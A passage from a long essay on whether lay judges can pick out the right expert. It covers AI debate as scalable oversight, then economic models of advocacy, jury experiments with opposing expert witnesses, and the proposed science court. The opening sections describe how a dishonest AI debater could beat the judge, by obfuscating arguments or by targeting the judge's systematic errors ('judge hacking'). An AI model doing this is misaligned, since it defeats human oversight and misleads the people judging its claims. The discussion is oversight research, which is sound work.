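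Obfuscated arguments greatly weaken the PSPACE result, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can do only quick computations, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. Debate is then, in principle, not much better than checking one adviser's proof.

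*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one reply. It assumes that people can write down a procedure for answering the question, which may include asking for human judgments, and that the honest debater can carry it out in a reasonable time. The honest debater can then compare its own run of the procedure with the opponent's, line by line, and point to the opponent's first error. This works even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, and the judge still checks very little. For procedures that involve chance, the paper also assumes that small errors in the human judgments change the result only slightly.

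The model works only if the honest debater has a procedure short enough to complete. A physician who recognises a disease from experience may have no such procedure. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an overview of this work, explains that obfuscated arguments return when researchers try to extend the model to debates that repeatedly break a large problem into smaller ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) therefore changes the second debater's job. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator can do this job without finding the mistake. If one of 1,024 steps is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each about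 a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The prover can't improve on these estimates without knowing which step is false, and the small doubts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

A dishonest estimator could attack a sound argument the same way, by giving each true step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The prover would then have to persuade the judge that the right figure is 100 percent, and few people can judge such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors deal with this by assuming that the argument is stable, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. A conclusion with several independent lines of evidence might qualify, but a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be true would not. Under this assumption, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the opponent. Nobody has shown how many important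 questions have stable arguments.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even when a debate reaches the right last step, the outcome depends on how the judge rules on it. Random mistakes are the easier kind to deal with, because a majority vote among several judges can correct them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews results, starting with Condorcet's in the eighteenth century, on when majority votes beat individual judgments. If 101 judges are each right 55 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 judges, it is almost always right. But if each judge is right only 45 percent of the time, voting makes the result worse, and a majority of 101 is right only about 16 percent of the time.

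Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes among judges as a remedy for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. But judges who share a bias do not make independent mistakes. This is a particular problem in debate because both debaters may accept a premise that the judge rejects. They then have no disagreement to argue about, and the judge may reject the right answer.

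Debaters who want to win also have a reason to look for the judge's weak points. Suppose an argument of 1,024 steps is sound, and a judge would rule correctly on all but ten of them, an average accuracy of about 99 percent. A dishonest opponent who knows the ten can challenge one of them and win every time. The outcome therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions the debaters choose to raise, which could be much lower than the average.

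Voudouris, Witte and Akata examined this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, systematic errors in judging could let dishonest debaters win, and a varied jury might reduce the risk because its members would make different mistakes. Adding more jurors does not help if they share a bias, and AI judges may share one. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, roughly 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers, and the rest came from rejecting right ones.

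*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, proposes another protection. It assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may change the judge's answers to at most a share ε of the questions, however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on the judge being right about any particular small set of questions.

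It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions that fall mostly within that 1 percent. The rule may also be too strict. A reader of the post pointed out that if the questions relevant to a dispute are only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, Bob can replace every answer that matters and Alice has no chance. It is also unclear how to measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. One suggestion is to have larger teams with more time and expertise check a sample.

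In training, a wrong verdict can affect more than the debate it decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who learn what is true from a series of verdicts, without seeing the correct answers. They constructed cases in which a learner with a perfect judge would make d mistakes in total, where d can be any constant above one. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts in these cases, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d times k for every learner. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. They also found cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would after a fixed number of mistakes.

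Lechner and colleagues also question the assumption, made in most of the theory, that AI systems know more than people because they can do longer computations. They think the gap is more likely to come from facts about the world that AI systems will have learned and people have not. Knowledge gained from a great many examples might not break down into small steps that anyone can check, as a long computation does.

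### Rival advocates with evidence

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, usually with parties who want a particular decision and hold evidence about it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assumed that these parties can hide evidence but cannot fake it, because the decision-maker can verify what they present. A sophisticated decision-maker may then need to hear from only one of them. If a car seller refuses to show the mileage, a suspicious buyer assumes the worst, so any seller whose mileage is better than that has a reason to reveal it.

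An unsophisticated buyer would take the seller's evidence at face value and infer nothing from what the seller leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between informed parties can protect even this buyer if their interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that whenever the buyer is about to make the wrong decision, at least one party prefers the decision the buyer would make with full information. That party will then produce the missing evidence. The buyer can be naive about the parties' motives but still has to understand the evidence.

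Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) why courts and other institutions use partisans instead of one neutral investigator. In their model, evidence may exist for either of two causes, and finding it takes effort. Investigators are paid according to the final decision. If one person investigates both causes, finding evidence for both leads to the same decision, and so the same pay, as finding none. Someone who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence on the other. Two advocates, each paid when their own cause wins, both have a reason to keep looking. But they also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their cause.

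In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein model a listener who must decide between two debaters. Each of five facts favours one debater or the other, and the debater with at least three should win. The debaters know all five facts, but the listener has time to hear only two. If only one debater speaks, the listener can number the facts, group 1, 2 and 3 together and 4 and 5 together, and require the speaker to present two favourable facts from the same group. A debater with at least three favourable facts can always do this. A debater with exactly two can do it only if both are in the same group, so the listener decides wrongly in four of the 32 possible combinations.

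A debate in which the second debater answers the first can reduce this to three. The listener has to decide in advance which facts count as an answer to which others. For example, if the first debater raises fact 1, the rule might accept only fact 2 as a reply. If the second debater raises a different fact, the two sides have one fact each, but the listener can infer that fact 2 probably favours the first debater too. This resembles Goldman's idea that unanswered points are evidence, but here the debaters cannot bluff, because the listener can see whom each fact they raise favours.

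*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) applies a similar approach to AI systems that take turns revealing true features of the world. In this model, even a debater who never lies can have a reason to confuse the judge or stall until time runs out.

All of these models rely on evidence that the judge can read, so they fit an information gap better than an expertise gap. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, genuine quotations from a hidden story served as the verifiable evidence. A radiologist can likewise show a jury an X-ray that is verifiably the patient's, but jurors who can't tell a tumour from a shadow still have to take someone's word for what it shows. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Modes of Communication* (2005) allows for this, because in its model understanding a message takes effort and depends on the receiver's ability. When the effort is too great, the receiver may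 rely on cues about the speaker's credibility instead, so a lay judge would be back to judging the arguer.

### Recognising the right answer

Psychologists have worked on the same problem in small groups, where one member knows the right answer and the others don't. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks* (1986) under which the correct member can demonstrate the answer to the others:

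1. The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as the rules of arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. The correct member has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Mathematics problems come close to meeting all four, and Laughlin and Ellis found that one correct member was usually enough for the group to adopt the right answer. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". When the answer is harder to demonstrate, as with vocabulary or general knowledge questions, a correct member usually needs support from at least one other member.

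A lay judge in a debate is like a group member who starts without the answer. Quotations and other evidence can meet the second condition, and a skilled debater with enough time can meet the fourth. An expertise gap means that the third condition is not met, but the formal models all assume that it is met at the point that decides the debate. In the complexity-theory models, the judge can check the last step. The models with human oracles treat people's answers as correct or assume that errors are rare enough. In the economic models, the judge can tell which side a piece of evidence supports.

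An honest expert could try to meet the third condition by teaching the judge the missing physics or medicine. But the opponent can teach the judge too, and none of these models covers which expert a beginner will believe.

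## Opposing expert witnesses before juries and judges

Jurors have to decide which expert to believe, whether or not they have learned the science. The English case of *Folkes v. Chadd*, first tried in 1781, depended on whether an embankment had caused a harbour to deteriorate. Diamond and Lempert (2018), in *Science & the Legal System*, recount that a fellow of the Royal Society gave engineering evidence at the first trial, and that by the third trial prestigious engineers were testifying on both sides. The court had to decide the question, though scientists still have no definite answer more than two hundred years later.

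Learned Hand, later a famous American judge, asked in a 1901 article how jurors could choose between opposing experts when both rely on experience "confessedly foreign in kind" to the jurors' own (quoted in Hans 2025, *Juries Judging Science*). Hand wrote that jurors need experts precisely because they are not competent to make such judgments. Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and thinks that telling jurors to go by a witness's credibility only appears to solve it.

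### How a trial handles expert evidence

In an American trial, each side normally chooses and pays its own experts. The lawyer who calls an expert questions the expert first. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the expert, looking for mistakes, exaggeration or bias, and may call another expert to give the opposite view. This resembles debate, except that the experts rarely confront each other. A lawyer, who may know little more science than the jurors do, chooses which points to attack.

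A judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert at all. In *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, Austin (2013) traces the two main standards for this decision. The first comes from the 1923 case of James Frye, a murder defendant who wanted to present the results of a blood-pressure test, a forerunner of the lie detector. The court refused because scientists did not generally accept the test. Under the Frye rule, a judge had to find out what the relevant scientists thought, but did not have to judge their reasons.

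In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess scientific reliability themselves. It suggested they consider whether a theory is falsifiable (some possible result would show it to be wrong), how often the method gives wrong results, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, and whether the field accepts it. In Goldman's terms, a judge applying Frye relies on agreement among experts, while a judge applying Daubert must follow part of the argument directly.

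The Supreme Court expected some bad science to get past judges, but trusted that cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof would protect jurors from it. Austin points out that the instructions could hardly work, because they tell jurors how sure they must be, not how to recognise a poor study. Psychologists have spent much of the time since 1993 testing cross-examination and opposing evidence.

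### Judges and lawyers

Few judges have scientific training. Hans cites a finding that only about 7 percent of federal judges earned a science or technology degree. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges about the Daubert criteria. Most agreed that judges should screen expert evidence, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. Far more understood peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can check without assessing the science.

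The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera describes more direct tests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Kovera and a colleague gave judges a description of evidence that a psychologist planned to present in a sexual harassment case. The evidence drew on a study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one with a basic flaw, such as a missing control group. The quality of the study made no difference to whether they would admit the evidence.

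Lawyers who read the same materials did no better. Ninety-five percent said they would ask the judge to exclude the evidence, however good the study was. When they planned their cross-examinations, they rarely mentioned flaws in the research. They challenged the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones, so these challenges would not help a juror tell good research from bad.

Training judges may help in easier cases. Baye and Wright found in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011) that parties in simple antitrust cases were less likely to appeal decisions by judges who had taken basic economics courses. In cases with complex economic evidence, the training had no clear benefit. Appeals are a rough measure of error, since a losing side can appeal a correct decision, and judges who sign up for economics courses may differ from those who don't. Still,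 the results are consistent with a short course closing a small expertise gap but not a large one.

### When the testimony is hard to follow

Goldman's analysis suggests that the more esoteric an argument is, the more listeners will judge the arguer rather than the argument. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested this with 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, who watched an hour-long video of an invented lawsuit. In it, a worker blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the cancer. One expert testified for each side.

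Cooper and colleagues varied the credentials and language of the worker's expert. He had either degrees from prestigious universities and a long list of publications, or a more modest record. He spoke either plainly, saying for example that PCBs caused liver disease in rats, or in technical terms such as "hepatomegaly". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. The company's expert always had excellent credentials and spoke technically.

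| Worker's expert | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, excellent credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, excellent credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Excellent credentials made jurors much more likely to believe the expert when he spoke technically, but gave him no advantage when he spoke plainly. Jurors who heard plain testimony seemed to prefer the expert with modest credentials, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Jurors answered about seven of ten true-or-false questions about the trial correctly, so they remembered much of what the experts had said but may not have known how to judge it.

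The experiment was small. Judging from the group sizes, the top two verdict figures represent 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but chance could easily produce it. The 47-point difference in jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs were to blame is stronger evidence. Neither result measures accuracy, because every version used the same evidence and none had a known answer. But the expert with excellent credentials did better when he was harder to understand, which suggests an unwelcome incentive.

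### What a second expert adds

An opposing expert could affect jurors in two ways. Suppose that 70 percent of jurors believe an expert with a sound study and 60 percent believe one with a flawed study. If the opponent teaches jurors to recognise the flaw, which psychologists call sensitivity, these figures might become 70 and 20. If the opponent only makes jurors doubt whatever the first expert says, which psychologists call scepticism, the figures might become 40 and 30, so the expert with the sound study would lose as much support as the one with the flawed study.

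Lora Levett and Kovera tried to tell the two apart in a 2008 experiment, which both Austin and Hans describe. Mock jurors read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which the defence called an expert. Depending on the version, the expert's research was sound, lacked a control group, or had a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss the research methods, or one who did.

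An opposing expert led to more guilty verdicts whether the defence expert's research was good or bad, and whether or not the opponent discussed its methods. Jurors had become more sceptical of the defence expert regardless of the quality of the research. Hans adds that jurors did notice some difference between good and bad research, but the opposing expert didn't make them any better at noticing it.

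Levett and Kovera's 2009 experiment on a sexual harassment case was slightly more encouraging. An opposing expert who explained the methods helped jurors see that a study with a control group was better than one without. Their ratings of the research improved, but their verdicts did not change accordingly. Similarly, participants in a later study, *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, could tell stronger expert testimony from weaker but often failed to apply the difference when deciding the case.

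A second, opposing expert can even undo what the first has taught jurors. In an experiment that Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod reported in 1995, jurors heard an eyewitness who had seen a crime under good or bad conditions. Jurors became more sensitive to these conditions when a psychologist explained how they affect memory. When a second psychologist then criticised the research, jurors became less sensitive to the conditions and more doubtful of the eyewitness. In a 2004 study by Cutler and Jennifer Devenport, a second expert also lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

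Even a single expert often fails to teach jurors much. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports a review of 12 early experiments with experts on eyewitness memory. In ten of them, the expert made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Eight of the experiments could test whether the expert also made jurors better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak, and only two found that effect.

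Scepticism can still be useful if jurors would otherwise believe an expert too readily. Hans describes a study by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which a prosecution expert said that fingerprints matched the defendant's. A defence expert could cancel the effect of this testimony by saying that the prints were too poor to judge, or that they ruled the defendant out. A defence expert who discussed methods and substantial error rates had less effect, although jurors need error rates to judge how much a reported match is worth. In a similar study of firearms evidence, however, testimony about the limits of the research reduced the prosecution expert's impact.

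Hearing both sides may also harden existing opinions. In an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each group thought the study on its own side was more convincing, and the groups ended further apart than they started.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination should have an advantage over a second expert, because the lawyer can point out a particular flaw while the witness is there to answer. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, tested cross-examination in another version of the PCB lawsuit. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six, which listened to a recording of the trial and then deliberated for up to half an hour.

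This time one answer was better than the other. One expert relied on a peer-reviewed rat study that had a control group and gave the animals PCBs in a realistic way. The other expert's study had none of these strengths. Salerno and colleagues swapped which side had the sound study, so that jurors could not consistently pick it just by favouring the worker or the company. Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study.

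The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating:

| | Expert with the sound study | Expert with the flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exposed, before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Flaws exposed, after deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 |
| Flaws not exposed, before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| Flaws not exposed, after deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 |

When a lawyer had exposed the flaws in cross-examination, deliberation raised the better expert's credibility rating and lowered the worse one's, which suggests that cross-examination did more than make jurors sceptical of both experts. Jurors who heard about the flaws were also more confident in the right verdict. When no lawyer had exposed the flaws, deliberation did little to help jurors who disliked thinking hard about problems, and may have made them less accurate.

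Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the sound study. A fifth reached no verdict in time, which would leave about 13 that agreed on the wrong one. This result calls for some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual answers, which on average favoured the sound study both before and after deliberation.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of flaw matters. According to Kovera's review, a well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a study failed to measure what it was meant to measure or that a psychological test gave unreliable scores. A missing control group is probably easier to explain to a beginner than these other flaws. In Austin's experiment, detailed questions about an intelligence test did not help jurors judge its reliability or validity, whether a lawyer or the judge asked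 them. Kovera also reports one success for opposing experts, in which the expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and how they undermined the conclusion.

In most of these experiments, nobody attacked the sound study with an equally polished but mistaken argument. Salerno and colleagues had a lawyer criticise only the research that deserved it. In a real trial or an AI debate, both sides would attack, and the lawyers in Kovera's study challenged good research as readily as bad. Attacks can also work without being true. In an experiment Austin describes, students read about a rape trial in which the lawyer began by questioning a psychologist's professional reputation. They thought less of the psychologist even when the psychologist denied the suggestion or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection.

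Both sides may also offer mistaken arguments. Suppose DNA from a crime scene matches the defendant, and 1 percent of people would match by chance. A prosecutor may say that the defendant is therefore 99 percent certain to be guilty. A defence lawyer may reply that the match is worthless because so many other people would match too. Hans explains that both are wrong because jurors should combine the match with the other evidence. If the culprit was equally likely to be any of 1,000 people, about ten innocent people would match in addition to the culprit, so the match would raise the probability of the defendant's guilt from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. A juror could hear both arguments, side with the better speaker and still not know the right figure.

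### Two verdicts and the science

Real trials seldom have a known answer, but in two American disputes over birth defects, enough research existed to compare with the courts' decisions. The first was *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*. Katie Wells was born in 1981 with serious birth defects, which her parents blamed on a spermicidal jelly made by Ortho. Judge Marvin Shoob tried the case without a jury, found for the family and awarded about $5 million. A court of appeals declined to overturn the decision, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

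The Scientist's *Federal Judges v. Science* sets this decision against the research. In 1983, after reviewing some 20 studies of groups of people, an expert committee told the US Food and Drug Administration that most of the evidence pointed to no association between spermicides and birth defects. Shoob nevertheless rejected the evidence of prominent epidemiologists. He wrote that he "paid close attention to each expert's demeanor and tone", the kind of cue that Brewer considers unreliable. He thought that one highly qualified witness lacked credibility and that another's manner suggested bias. He also had a more objective reason to doubt one main witness, who had failed to disclose something. Studies of groups cannot rule out that the jelly harmed a particular child, but they gave little reason to think that it had.

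The second dispute was over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Austin explains that the families in the Daubert case had eight experts who linked it to birth defects. The experts relied on tests on animals and cells, on the drug's chemical resemblance to other harmful substances, and on a new analysis that pooled earlier studies of mothers. The manufacturer's epidemiologist replied that no published study had found a statistically significant association. The lower courts ruled for the company without a trial. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that they could apply its new test, which now governs what expert testimony federal juries may hear. The families lost again, and no jury ever decided the case.

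Juries did decide other Bendectin cases, and they disagreed. In 1985 a jury in Cincinnati found that the drug had not caused the birth defects in hundreds of combined cases. The next year, in *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell*, a jury in Washington awarded a family more than $1 million, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because of the weight of published research. The manufacturer had stopped selling Bendectin in 1983, but in 2013 the Food and Drug Administration approved a drug with the same two active ingredients for the same use. The Cincinnati jury was therefore probably right and the Washington jury probably wrong, although both had heard experts from each side.

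These cases show that lay judges can side with the weaker science, but not how often they do. People remember them because the verdicts were controversial. Wells is also a poor argument for replacing juries with judges, since a judge decided it without a jury.

### Real juries at work

Mock trials can show whether a change in procedure affects jurors, but they also can't show how often real juries get the science wrong. Cooper and colleagues' jurors watched a one-hour video with no cross-examination and never discussed it. Salerno and colleagues' jurors were mostly about 19 years old and had half an hour to talk. Real jurors may hear evidence for weeks, know that their verdict matters, and have other evidence besides the experts'. In the experiments, jurors are counted as accurate when they agree with the better study, although a flawed study can reach a true conclusion. The flaws are textbook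 ones that researchers can insert and remove, whereas opposing experts in a real trial may each have respectable research.

Hans draws on studies of real trials to defend juries. In one project, Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only about 6 percent were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. During deliberations, jurors with a better understanding of the evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence. This behavior is much closer to following an argument than to judging the person making it, although a juror who asks a good question may still be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

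Judges and juries also tend to agree. In a classic study by Kalven and Zeisel, judges recorded the verdict they would have given in jury trials, and they agreed with the jury in 78 percent of both criminal and civil cases. Later research found similar rates, and disagreement was no more common in complex cases than in simple ones. Hans takes this as a sign that the disagreements do not come mainly from jurors failing to understand the evidence.

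However, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, as Hans partly concedes. If a judge and a jury agree 78 percent of the time, each could be right about 87 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, or only 60 percent of the time if they share nearly three-quarters of their mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely because judges and jurors are both laypeople in most sciences. If difficult science confuses them in the same way, they could agree as often in complex cases as in simple ones while being wrong more often.

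Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had already studied closely, including disputes over polluted groundwater, trade secrets and the workings of markets. He judged 11 of the verdicts to be highly or moderately defensible and two to be hard to defend. "Defensible" is a looser standard than correct, and it depended on Lempert's own judgment. He also found that jurors often didn't need to understand all of the science. In the trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to mystify them, but nearly all of them favoured a sensible verdict because the dispute did not depend on it.

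One of Lempert's cases also shows the danger of hearing only one expert. Several workers with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the jury awarded damages as if every worker would become as ill as the worst affected. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called no witness to explain this. A simple, true correction from an opposing expert might have prevented the mistake.

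### Remedies

Reformers have proposed many ways to help jurors with expert evidence. Courts once used special juries of people with relevant knowledge or more education. Reviving them would directly narrow the gap in expertise between jurors and witnesses, but Hans advises against it, partly because knowledgeable people can be good at defending what they already believe, and partly because varied juries tend to deliberate better.

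Researchers have tested whether some of the gentler remedies improve jurors' understanding, as well as whether jurors like them. Hans and colleagues showed mock jurors a one-hour trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA from hairs. Some jurors could take notes, some could ask questions, some received a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, and some received a checklist to guide their decision. The notebooks and checklists improved understanding. Taking notes and asking questions did not, although they have helped in other studies and may matter more in a trial that lasts for weeks. Deliberation also improved understanding, especially among jurors with less formal education, who had understood less at the start.

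These results measure comprehension, but a juror who understands both experts perfectly may still not know which one is right, as the iceberg puzzle shows. A tutorial before the testimony might supply some of the missing knowledge, though someone has to decide what it teaches. One video greatly increased viewers' knowledge of the patent system, yet some patent lawyers objected that it favoured the patent office's point of view.

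Another proposal is to have opposing experts testify back to back or together. Diamond expects that hearing them back to back would make them easier to compare, since in an ordinary trial they may appear weeks apart, and this is plausible. In Australia, courts often question opposing experts side by side and let them respond to each other, a practice known as concurrent evidence. This would bring a trial closer to debate, as would the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's proposed science court. Support for concurrent evidence comes mostly from the judges, lawyers and experts who have taken part. They can say whether it saved time or made the disagreement clearer, but they usually can't know whether it led to the right answer.

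Judges can also appoint a neutral expert, who has no client to please. This removes one source of bias, but nobody seems to have shown that it makes verdicts more accurate. The judge has much the same problem choosing this expert as jurors have choosing between the parties' experts. Jurors may defer to the appointed expert even where the field is divided or the expert is mistaken. The parties can guard against this by calling their own experts, but then jurors are again comparing experts whose science they cannot check.

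## The science court and other panels for expert disputes

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "institution for scientific judgment", in which scientists would hear both sides of a technical dispute and publish their conclusions about the facts. A court that appoints its own expert, by contrast, still leaves the verdict to people who don't know the science.

Kantrowitz was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, which combine unsettled science with a political or moral choice. Governments often have to make them before scientists agree (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). Officials usually consulted a scientific advisory committee, but Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and were not accountable to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific question from the policy question, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975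 he added cross-examination to the proposal.

The idea attracted little attention until the mid-1970s, when scientists were arguing publicly about nuclear power and other technologies. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who had independently proposed something similar, describes the period in *The Science Court* (1993). Hundreds of scientists signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power and hundreds signed another in favour, so readers could not settle the question by counting experts.

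### The task force's design

In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to develop the proposal, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. Journalists called it the "science court", a name Kantrowitz disliked. Martin (1979), in *Procedures for Decisionmaking Under Conditions of Scientific Uncertainty*, sets out the procedure as it stood after a public meeting that September:

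1. The organisers choose a two-sided dispute that a government agency has to settle, and find money for both sides.
2. With the help of interested groups, they choose a scientist to argue each side, called a case manager.
3. They propose a referee and three judges, whom both case managers must accept.
4. The case managers list their factual claims in order of importance. The judges strike out any value judgments, and each case manager accepts or challenges the other's claims.
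5. A mediator tries to narrow the disagreement over the challenged claims.
6. The case managers write papers on the claims still in dispute. Each then faces cross-examination by the other and by the judges.
7. After a second attempt at mediation, the judges publish an opinion on whatever remains. They say how probable each claim is and what research would help, but do not recommend a policy.

Like the AI debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, this procedure narrows a large dispute to a few points. But it also produces a list of facts that both sides accept, which is useful even if the judges never rule. The task force called truth "elusive" and aimed instead for a "defensible, credible" technical basis for urgent decisions, in a passage quoted in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000).

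The judges were to be established scientists from fields neighboring the one in dispute. The task force excluded researchers in the disputed field because they might already have taken sides. It preferred scientists to laypeople because it thought "scientifically sophisticated outsiders" could best compare the arguments, tell real disagreements from apparent ones and suggest studies to resolve them.

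Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, give an example of a claim that such a judge might see through. An opponent of supersonic aircraft wanted a science court to consider whether there was "probable cause" to believe that their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". The claim is vaguer than it looks, because "probable cause" has no clear scientific meaning and even a tiny reduction would count as "up to 20 percent". A layperson could understand this once someone pointed it out, but a scientist is more likely to notice it without help.

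Near-experts also start with knowledge that many sciences share, such as how to read a margin of error or tell whether a test measures what it should. In the mock trials, cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group but not a poor measure. A scientist from a neighbouring field should be able to recognise both. This narrows the expertise gap but doesn't close it, because the dispute may depend on something that only specialists know. Judges from fields closer to the dispute would have more of this specialist knowledge, but would also be more likely to have an opinion already. Martin notes that nobody had specified how far away a judge's field should be.

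Lawyers have noticed that expert judges are harder to fool. Mazur quotes Phillip Sperber's 1985 advice that a party with a doubtful patent should avoid an expert arbitrator, who would know exactly how weak the patent was, and take its chances with a judge who lacked technical experience. The advice is telling because Sperber's aim was to win, though he had no measurements to support it.

### Minnesota and New York

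About 250 people attended the public meeting in Leesburg, Virginia. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the proposal's most famous critic and ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977, leaders of major scientific societies had endorsed one too.

That year Minnesota's new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line in the west of the state. A small grant paid for a mediator, who tried to get the utilities and the line's opponents to agree on a procedure. They never did, and the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978. Opponents of such lines feared that the electromagnetic fields were dangerous. They also objected that utilities could force farmers to sell land and that the lines would encourage nuclear power, and even a correct verdict on the health risks would not have resolved those objections.

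Critics took the failure in Minnesota as proof that a science court would never work. Kantrowitz replied in December 1978 that nobody had tried one there, and he claimed two successes elsewhere. He said the threat of a science court had brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said a government energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. These examples suggest that the procedure could get experts to engage with each other, but Kantrowitz was its chief advocate, and neither example shows that the experts reached the right answer. Banks (1980) reviewed the Minnesota case in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* and still called the proposal "inherently unworkable".

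Mazur tested the early stages in a similar dispute in New York State. He acted as referee between Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who thought the fields from power lines might be harmful, and four experts who disagreed. The two sides had had almost no direct contact in about three years of controversy.

Becker and Marino first claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that power lines probably do cause them, and that nobody can show these effects to be harmless. Their opponents complained that these claims were impossible to refute. To disprove the first, for instance, they would have had to show that the fields could never cause any biological effect. Becker and Marino then revised their claims, saying that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would tend to differ from unexposed people in growth, blood pressure, reaction time and other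 measures. One opponent still found this almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements, but two found it specific enough to disagree with. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding, because Becker and Marino had believed that one opponent considered biological effects impossible, and he told Mazur that he did not.

Mazur had shown that a referee could turn vague accusations into claims scientists could test. But the experts who defended the power lines then refused to debate them. Some feared that a public hearing would give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve. Mazur later found that in every trial he knew of, as in this dispute, the side losing the political fight wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be persuaded to take part.

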